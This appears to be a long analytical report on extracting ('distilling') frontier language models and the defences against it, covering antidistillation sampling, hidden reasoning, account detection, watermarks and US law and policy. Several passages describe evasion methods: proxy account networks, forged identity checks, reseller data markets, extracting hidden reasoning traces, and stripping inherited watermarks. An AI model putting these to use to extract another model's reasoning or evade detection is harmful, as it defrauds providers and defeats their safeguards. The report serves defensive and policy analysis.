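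The teacher's final answers can help train a student even without the reasoning behind them. They are poor text to imitate, as the Qwen student scored only 6.1 per cent on GSM8K when Ma and colleagues trained it on final answers alone. But correct answers are enough to score a student's attempts in reinforcement learning. The grades, tests and programming tasks that Chinese companies reportedly obtained from Claude contain no reasoning that the model's owner could spoil. To make them useless for training, the owner would have to give customers wrong grades and broken tests.

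Reinforcement learning can also repair a badly taught student. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student with half a billion parameters on traces from antidistillation sampling at three strengths. These lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level, and all three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on normal traces. Only the strongest version, which had made the teacher nearly useless, did lasting harm to the student.

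This evidence is weaker than it seems, because distillation barely helped the student in the first place. Reinforcement learning alone gave it an average of 40.3 per cent on three mathematics tests, and training on normal traces first raised this to only 41.6. A defence that removed the whole benefit of distillation would have lowered the score by just 1.3 points, which is hard to detect. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.2 points from training on traces first, so it would have made a better test. The general criticism still holds, because a serious laboratory will use reinforcement learning anyway, and the other papers measure the student before that stage.

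The copier's student also differs from the owner's stand-in. Among small models, this has mattered less than one might expect, since traces produced with Qwen stand-ins also harmed Llama and Gemma students. A difference in size could matter more. PART lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score by 20 per cent of its normal level, and a 32-billion-parameter student's by 9 per cent. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger students losing more, but their largest student had 8 billion parameters. Nobody has published such a test on a student with hundreds of billions of parameters, the kind that the accused laboratories train.

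Finally, a copier can easily notice a very large effect. Javaheri and colleagues measured 49.9 per cent on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before any further training. Their scoring may differ from that of the editing papers, but students that score 11 to 14 per cent are almost certainly worse than the model the copier started with. A copier who tests the student after a small training run will see this, throw the traces away and try something else. The defence has wasted some of the copier's time and money, which may be worth doing, but the copier still has a working base model and a set of correct answers.

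### The cost to honest users

People read a model's reasoning to check its answer or to learn how to solve the problem themselves. Anti-distillation damages these uses most, because an explanation that helps a person is often good training text too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A copier might send the same request, and leaving out steps would hurt both. The researchers doubt that a provider could accept even the mildest version of anti-distillation they tested, since customers would move to a competitor whose model is easier to use.

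Trace editing seems better for users because it keeps the right answers, and automatic judges rate its text highly. A Gemini model rated the readability of rewritten traces at 3.73 out of 5, against 3.96 for the originals. But Ma and colleagues had selected an instruction that explicitly tells the rewriter to confuse non-specialists, and a language model's rating is poor evidence of whether a fourteen-year-old could use the text for help with homework. The evidence for PART is somewhat better. Ding and colleagues collected 124 comparisons from 31 people, most of whom found the edited traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. The questionnaire did not test whether people could follow the edited traces as easily or find errors in them.

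The reasoning shown to users should be accurate as well as readable. If a provider rewrites it or removes expressions of uncertainty, an engineer who reads it to check a calculation may trust an answer that they would have questioned after reading the original. The provider can keep the original for its own monitoring, but customers and outside auditors see only the altered version, so the provider should at least tell them that it has been changed.

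Some companies already alter what their models receive or return. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a defence that silently adds descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. For companies that show only summaries of reasoning traces, the realistic use of anti-distillation would be to show customers more of the reasoning without giving copiers the original traces. PART suits that purpose better than methods that offer stronger protection.

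Hartman and colleagues describe a different approach, developed by Zibo Diao and colleagues, that tries to leave honest users unaffected. It uses the same random choices when generating answers to similar questions from different accounts. A single customer sees nothing unusual, but a copier who spreads similar questions over thousands of accounts gets less variety than the number of answers suggests. Each answer is still useful for training, so a copier with enough different questions could learn from all of them.

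## How much do hidden reasoning and access controls reduce extraction?

Companies that sell closed models mostly leave the models' answers intact, but they withhold the material most useful for training a copy and try to block customers who collect the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new measures had cut the data copiers harvest from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. However, Anthropic still sells Claude's answers, and copiers who can't get enough data from it can go to another company or buy other people's conversations.

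### What providers withhold

Providers restricted access to logits after the 2024 attacks on the last layer. This deprives copiers of soft targets, a small loss to anyone who planned to train on text anyway. Where a provider returns no probabilities, honest developers lose a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a company uses a model to sort email. With probabilities, the company can delete a message that is spam with 99 per cent probability and send one at 55 per cent to an employee. With text alone, it sees "spam" both times. It could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but for a borderline message this would give the probability only to within about 10 percentage points.

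Reasoning traces are more useful to a copier than final answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, calls them a prime target. Providers that hide the exact trace often show a summary instead. In Anthropic's test on SWE-bench Verified, a student model trained on summaries still solved about nine-tenths as many problems as one trained on full traces. Ma and colleagues found that final answers alone were much less useful for training a smaller student model on school mathematics.

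Results differ on whether the advantage of full traces survives reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's test on programming and defensive security, the students with exact traces were still ahead after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei. But Javaheri and colleagues found that data anyone can easily get from current APIs ended up improving a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for a copier to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

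Both results could be right, since a light round of reinforcement learning preserves more of the initial difference than a long one. OpenAI tested the skills that copiers want, while Javaheri and colleagues used much smaller student models than a serious laboratory would train. If the Javaheri finding holds for large models, hiding the exact traces would hinder such a laboratory very little.

Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest developers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, an agent told to free disk space might reason that last year's backups are no longer needed. A developer who reads this can stop the agent in time, but a summary might mention only that it is removing old files. The provider can monitor the original trace, but it doesn't know which backups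 the customer wants to keep.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden

A provider can't simply delete a reasoning trace after the model answers, because the model may need it for the next step. The customer's program normally sends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic therefore returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block, which the program stores and sends back but can't read. In 2026 a research project led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen found that outsiders could recover such hidden reasoning word for word from most providers' models, according to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

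Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, sets out stricter rules. The API now returns an error if a developer sends back a block of reasoning without the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. The first rule initially applied to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

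Legitimate programs change earlier messages too. A long programming session eventually becomes too long for the model to take in, so many programs replace the oldest messages with a summary. Developers of these programs now have to rewrite them, use Anthropic's own summarising tool, or let the API drop the affected reasoning. The last option can significantly increase the number of tokens that Claude generates and the developer pays for. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

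The account rule also has some benefit for customers. A block of reasoning may contain private information that someone checking a transcript before sharing it cannot see. Under the new rule, a stranger who gets the transcript can't use the block.

Similarly, OpenAI's API drops the model's earlier reasoning if the messages before it have changed, and classifiers check the output for leaked reasoning before the customer receives it.

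### Finding copiers among customers

A single request is seldom enough to identify a copier. In February, Anthropic published an example of a prompt that copiers had used, which told Claude that it was an expert data analyst and asked for insights backed by complete reasoning. Any analyst might write that prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

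Looking for unusually busy accounts is not enough to detect copying. In the first Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported, which ran from 22 April to 5 June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. A single programmer using an agent could exceed that in a morning. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together, and proxy networks make this difficult by mixing copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network that was running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

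Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a trade that has grown up around such checks. Some businesses register accounts in bulk, others forge identity documents, and if forgery fails, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the check in person. Recruiting a person takes far more effort than supplying a phone number, so the checks probably do some good, but they also inconvenience honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said AI companies have to manage a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

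Companies can also share information, because a payment card or network address that one has linked to extraction may turn up at another. Anthropic, for example, shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. A weekly list of banned accounts is too slow to be much use against a network that replaces them the same day, but payment methods and servers are probably harder to replace.

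### What a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate means

Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It reportedly flags fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests by mistake, a false-positive rate close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of extraction attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of honest requests. This is a very good classifier, but most of the people it blocks could still be honest if copiers are rare.

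| Extraction attempts among all requests | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. The provider moves down the table as its defence succeeds. If copiers give up, the classifier has fewer of them to catch but still blocks about 100,000 honest requests a day.

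Agents make false alarms more noticeable, because one task can involve many requests. If each request has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a task with 50 requests has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one. This assumes the errors are independent, which they surely aren't. Most customers will probably never see a false alarm, while a researcher who studies how models reason may see them constantly.

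A provider can get much better evidence by counting flags per account. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests would get one false flag on average, and its chance of getting ten or more would be about one in nine million if errors were independent. An account that made 1,000 extraction attempts would get about 950 flags. Counting could still implicate an unlucky researcher or miss a copier who sends only a few requests from each of thousands of accounts.

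Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The charge makes it expensive to test the defences repeatedly, but Anthropic acknowledges that an honest customer can also pay for a request it wrongly blocked.

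### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's October figure is for the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted, which was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

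Anthropic made this measurement itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. If the new controls led some copiers to switch to undetected methods or to another company's model, the count would fall just as it would if they had stopped.

Collecting fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make a copy worse, either. A copier who used to collect 100 billion reasoning tokens would still get 10 billion after a tenfold reduction and 1 billion after a hundredfold one. The students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion. So the reduction could leave a small operation with too few tokens and a large one with enough, at a higher price per token. Anthropic could test this by training one student on what a copier could collect before the new controls and another on what the same copier can collect now.

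The result is also very recent. When Anthropic published it, the rule for new accounts had been in force for at most six weeks, so no copier had yet had months to adapt to these controls. The figure also counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't cover attacks that ignore the hidden reasoning and use data anyone can easily get from the API, like those Javaheri and colleagues demonstrated on closed models.

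On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The earliest activity that OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, so the operators may have had weeks before anyone noticed. They got at the reasoning by manipulating interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, getting into a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Encryption alone could not have prevented this, since a model has to be able to read its own reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link.

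In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defence that combines changes to the models' training with safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

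At those rates, a copier would need about two attempts per success against the older model and 500 against the newer one. That is a large improvement, but a copier who could make 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also has to stop accounts that keep trying. The average could also hide a weak spot. If 99 kinds of attack never worked and one worked 20 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.2 per cent, but a copier who found the one that worked would use only that one.

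We can't tell from the two companies' results whose model is better protected, because they measured different things. OpenAI measured how often attacks succeeded in its own tests, which can include only the attacks its testers thought of. Anthropic measured what real copiers took, including by methods it had not anticipated, but it could count only the copying it noticed.

### Resellers and less protected models

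Uren, writing for Lawfare in July, expects US government efforts against distillation to have little effect, because the copying is a by-product of a much larger grey market. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China want to use American models but cannot buy access directly, so they buy it from resellers at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split single subscriptions among several customers. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers.

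Detection works badly against this trade because the requests come from real people doing their own work, so they share no template or narrow target. A provider can still find and ban the reseller's accounts, but whoever bought the conversations keeps them. The buyer risks getting lower-quality data, because some resellers charge for a frontier model and secretly pass the requests to a cheaper one, and a laboratory that trained on those records would be learning from the cheaper model.

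Hidden reasoning is a better defence here. A recorded conversation contains the model's answers and an encrypted block that the buyer can't read, and under Anthropic's account rule, moving the record to a new account doesn't help. The October result suggests that a company can make resellers' records less valuable without shutting the resellers down, although the records still contain all the answers and code that customers received. The result doesn't refute Uren's argument, which predates Anthropic's rules and was mainly about what the government could do.

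Copiers can also switch to a model with weaker protection. 许 reports that Anthropic warned of this in October and urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build similar defences. They have a financial reason not to, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of requests. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, every trillion would have brought in $10 million. A competitor that does nothing about distillation can collect that money instead.

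If all the best models were well protected, a copier who switched models would at least have to use a worse teacher. OpenAI's November statement includes advice for other companies, so both developers are working toward this. But Lambert considers the best open-weight models good enough as teachers already, and nobody can cut off access to a model that the copier has downloaded.

A government could go further and restrict who may use a model at all. The United States briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them at the end of June. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using the models. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat they are worried about. The question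 is sensible for companies too, because the milder controls already burden honest developers and nobody has yet measured how much worse those controls make the copies.

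## Can an owner prove that a model was copied, and what can the law do?

Access controls sometimes fail, so a developer may want to prove afterwards that a rival trained on its model's answers. Account records can't prove this, so the developer needs evidence from the rival's model. A watermark in the answers can provide that evidence, unless the rival removes the watermark. Even good evidence is of limited use in court, because American law doesn't clearly forbid training on another model's answers.

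### Watermarks that pass to the student

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the standard text watermark in 2023. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, often half, as a favoured list. It adds a small amount to the logits of these tokens, so the model picks them more often. Suppose the text so far is "The weather was", and "lovely" and "pleasant" each have a 50 per cent chance of coming next. If only "pleasant" is on the list, adding 1 to its logit raises its probability to 73 per cent. Readers won't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses favoured tokens.

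A watermark's signal is weak where the model has little choice of next word. After "She put the milk back in the", a watermark that favours "cupboard" raises that word's probability only from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent, and the model still almost always writes "fridge". Code and calculations, the material copiers most want, are harder to watermark because they are full of such positions.

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preferences. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues call this radioactivity. To test a suspect model, the owner has it write some text and counts the favoured tokens:

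*z* = (*G* − *γN*) / √(*Nγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *G* is how many of them are on the list, and *γ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose the suspect model writes 1,000 tokens and 560 are on the list, when chance would put about 500 there. Then *z* is (560 − 500) / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 60 / 15.8, which is about 3.8. A model not trained on watermarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 tests.

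This calculation treats each token as separate evidence. But if the student writes "The weather was pleasant" 50 times, the repeats reflect a single habit, so Sander and colleagues remove them before counting.

Mixing watermarked answers with other training data weakens the student's habit, but the owner can compensate by collecting more text.

| Share of the student's tokens on the list | Tokens needed for *z* = 3.8 |
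|---|---|
| 56% | 1,000 |
| 53% | 4,000 |
| 51% | 36,000 |
| 50.1% | 3.6 million |

The test becomes fragile at the bottom of the table. If ordinary English used the favoured tokens 50.1 per cent of the time, an innocent model would get the same score. An owner should therefore also run the count on unrelated models, and repeat it with keys that were never used. Testing many suspects also makes a false alarm more likely. With 1,000 innocent models and a threshold of 3.8, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is about 7 per cent.

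Sander and colleagues detected the watermark with high confidence when only 5 per cent of a student's fine-tuning text carried it. They had the student's weights, so they could compute its probabilities directly instead of collecting enough of its output. This helps American developers, because many of the Chinese companies they accuse of copying publish their weights. But the method works only if the owner watermarked the answers before the copier collected them.

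### How well the signal survives

Copiers can remove the watermark that a student model inherits from its teacher's text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting the teacher's text before training and counteracting the watermark when the trained student generates text. Rewriting aimed at the particular watermark eliminated the inherited signal, while general paraphrasing was less thorough. Counteracting the watermark during generation also eliminated the signal, and it preserved what the student had learned. A watermark therefore works best against a copier who doesn't suspect it is there.

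Further training can remove the watermark even if the copier isn't trying to. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Chenchen Gu and colleagues found that student models lost the watermark after fine-tuning on ordinary text. Students also needed many more examples to learn the subtler watermarks, which distort the teacher's text least. A provider that wants to keep its customers will prefer a subtle watermark, even though it is less likely to show up in a copy.

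Ma and colleagues have a different objection, which is that watermarks based on counting tokens force the owner to choose between missing copies and accusing innocent models. This gives a copier plausible deniability. Their alternative is trace rewriting, which can also make a student worse. A language model rewrites each of the teacher's reasoning traces so that a chosen trigger goes with a chosen target. For instance, the rewritten traces might always mark a check of the units with an unusual symbol. The owner later gives the suspect model the trigger and sees whether it responds with the target.

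Ma and colleagues set four conditions for such a watermark. It must show up reliably in students trained on the altered traces and almost never in students trained on normal ones, and it must not make either the student or the teacher less accurate. They report that a few questions are enough to detect it, with essentially no false alarms. But they assume the copier wants to imitate one particular teacher. If a laboratory mixes traces from several models, or uses Claude to clean its own data, the association would appear much less often in its training data. The method also works only if the copier can read the traces, and Anthropic and OpenAI now hide theirs.

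A fingerprint can also be designed around how students learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling, in which the teacher chooses tokens that make a stand-in student worse at mathematics. In the adapted version, the teacher favours tokens that will make the fingerprint easiest to detect in the student later. For the same loss of quality, this fingerprint was easier to detect than ordinary watermarks, even when the real student had a different design from the stand-in.

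### When a model calls itself ChatGPT

Watermarks require preparation, so public accusations often start with clues that require none. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof of copying.

A model's statement that OpenAI made it is weak evidence of copying, because the public web is full of ChatGPT's answers. People post them in forums and articles, and researchers have published WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. A developer who trains a model on crawled web pages will include this text without opening an OpenAI account. The model learns that when someone asks an AI assistant who made it, the reply is often "OpenAI".

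Suppose 60 per cent of models distilled directly from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 30 per cent of other models do too. Someone who put the chance that a developer had distilled ChatGPT at 50 per cent should raise it to only 67 per cent after seeing the developer's model use the name. The real percentages are unknown, and the second probably rises as language models write more of the web. If a model never uses the name, that also proves little, because a developer can easily remove it from the training data or teach the model a different one.

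A model may also inherit a watermark indirectly, either from the public web, if customers post enough watermarked answers there, or from an open-weight model whose developer did the copying. In both cases, a high *z* score would correctly indicate that the suspect model learned from the owner's text, but it wouldn't show who extracted the text or whether they broke any rule. An owner would therefore want to combine the test with account records, for example by watermarking answers to a group of suspicious accounts with a key used nowhere else.

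### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

The owner's simplest legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using the models' outputs to develop competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who opened a fraudulent account accepted the terms, though under a false name and perhaps in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, may never have agreed to them. A court would also have to estimate the damages, and nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the outputs helped them.

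Copyright gives a model's owner little protection for its output. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it refused protection for a picture credited solely to a machine. Much of a model's text may therefore belong to nobody. If a customer has contributed enough to an answer to make it protectable, the rights more likely belong to the customer, and OpenAI's terms assign the customer any rights OpenAI has in the output.

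Copyright also protects the wording of a text, not the skill of writing it. A student model can learn to debug programs from its teacher without reproducing any of the teacher's sentences. It may even have a different architecture, which is one reason the law firm Fenwick, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, doubts that conventional intellectual property law would treat distillation as direct copying.

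Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's weights and code clearly qualify. The answers it sells to millions of people probably don't, and the federal statute expressly permits reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, because the provider tries to keep them secret. The statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a copier's use of fake identities would help the owner's case, although it wouldn't make an ordinary answer a secret.

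Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* considers unauthorised-access charges under computer fraud laws a more direct fit than trade secret charges, given the deliberate use of false credentials. It still advises against starting with prosecutions, because American courts would struggle to bring defendants in China to trial. It instead recommends export controls and sanctions, which the government can impose without first winning a lawsuit.

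### NSTM-4

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). The *Science* page of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gives its full title as "Memorandum on Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". Michael Kratsios, who leads OSTP, addressed the memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies.

It commits the government to telling American AI companies which foreign actors are attempting large-scale distillation and how, helping the companies coordinate their defences, and working with them on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" such distillation. The government will also explore "a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

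The memo imposes no penalties and sets no deadline for introducing them. It accuses copiers of taking capabilities and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, also warns that distillation can remove security protocols and the mechanisms meant to keep a model's answers ideologically neutral. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a Washington research institute, argues that NSTM-4 needs specific accountability mechanisms and should link distillation to access to advanced chips.

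Even helping companies coordinate is difficult, because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about this risk was limiting what AI companies told each other about distillation. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement, which reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

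The State Department reacted faster. The day after the memo came out, it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

In July, Kratsios made the accusation more specific. He wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

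### Bills and sanctions

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which members of the House introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later without objection. If it became law, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.

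The Commerce Department would then decide whether to put the named companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may export to them. The president could also choose to freeze their property under emergency economic powers. Just Security defends this discretion because the president could offer to withdraw the threat in bargaining, which would be impossible if the penalty were automatic. It also values the investigation because investigators would have to find out how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's models.

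*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports critics' concerns that the bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service to define its target. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could widen the reach of a federal sanction by rewriting its own terms. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of capabilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, so that the list doesn't depend on the word of the AI companies.

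Congress had not passed the bill by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. The act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

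Under existing law, the government can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed none of the model companies for distillation.

A listing might not stop a determined copier anyway. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but this did not prevent the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu about 17 months later. The list restricts a company's legal purchases, and a laboratory that uses a reseller's accounts is already hiding its identity. The threat of listing can deter distillation only if a company is not yet on the list and would lose more from being added than it would gain from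 Claude's answers.

Moonshot has more to lose, because it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Chip restrictions are also moving faster in Congress than the distillation bill. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These measures would hurt laboratories whether or not they distil, so the measures give them no particular reason to stop distilling.

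Freezing a laboratory's property could disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process.

### Is the complaint fair?

American developers argue that copiers benefit from an investment without sharing its cost. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, thinks China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind, spend 5 to 10 per cent as much, and overtake American companies once those companies run out of money. He gave no source for the percentage. Hansen also argues that a longer American lead would give developers more time to make their models safe.

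Many people had little sympathy for the complaint because the companies making it had trained on other people's writing without asking. When OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in 2025, the website 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". *Distilling the arguments down* points out that AI companies object to others using their models' answers to build competing models, much as authors object to AI companies using their books to build products that compete with books. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", though he runs a competitor.

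Just Security replies that the cases differ. The Chinese laboratories got access by fraud, and their models may end up in the Chinese military. Authors can sue an American company in an American court, while an American company has little chance of collecting damages from a laboratory in Beijing.

The point about courts is a good one. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The point about access is less clear, because downloading pirated books also avoids the normal terms of sale. The ruling suggests that learning from a text is acceptable but obtaining it dishonestly is not. If the same standard applied to both sides, Anthropic would have a fair complaint about the fake accounts and a much weaker one about the training.

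The national security argument doesn't depend on whether American developers behaved well. It supports action against foreign laboratories with military links, but it doesn't justify stopping an American university or start-up from training on answers it paid for, which the developers' terms of service also restrict. In most industries, a company may buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. If AI companies could forbid this, the few that already have the best models would be harder to catch up with, and their customers would probably pay more. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3's weights and advertises its low price per token, so users benefit from the model even if some of its ability came from Claude.

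Kratsios accepts part of this argument. When he accused Moonshot in July, he also praised legitimate distillation for its "vital role" in open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. The definition that the bill's critics prefer, fraud combined with systematic extraction, would cover about the same conduct. It would exclude ordinary research, but it might also miss a laboratory that opens no accounts and buys other people's conversations from a reseller.

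## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and what does it cost to copy one?

Representative Harrigan's guess that China could spend 5 to 10 per cent as much as American companies may be roughly right or badly wrong, depending on which costs it covers. The cost of developing a model includes the final training run, earlier experiments and failed runs, staff, and data. Published figures usually cover only the final run. Figures for copying often cover even less, because a copier starts with a model that somebody else paid to train.

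### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known training cost is the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3, whose base model the company later turned into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
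| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of this kind needs about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per hour.

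DeepSeek presented the $5.6 million as the cost of training V3, not of developing it. Its report excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The table also omits salaries. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 100 of them would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, roughly two to four times as much as the training run. At OpenAI or Anthropic, where junior researchers earn about $350,000, the same number would cost about $35 million.

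Experiments can cost more than the training they prepare for. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the weights. The search took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek reported less than a seventh of that for all of V3's post-training. Hardware trouble also adds to the cost. A similar search for Olmo 3's preference-tuning stage should have taken 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched it over several days.

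According to Epoch AI, AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what the leading companies have already tried.

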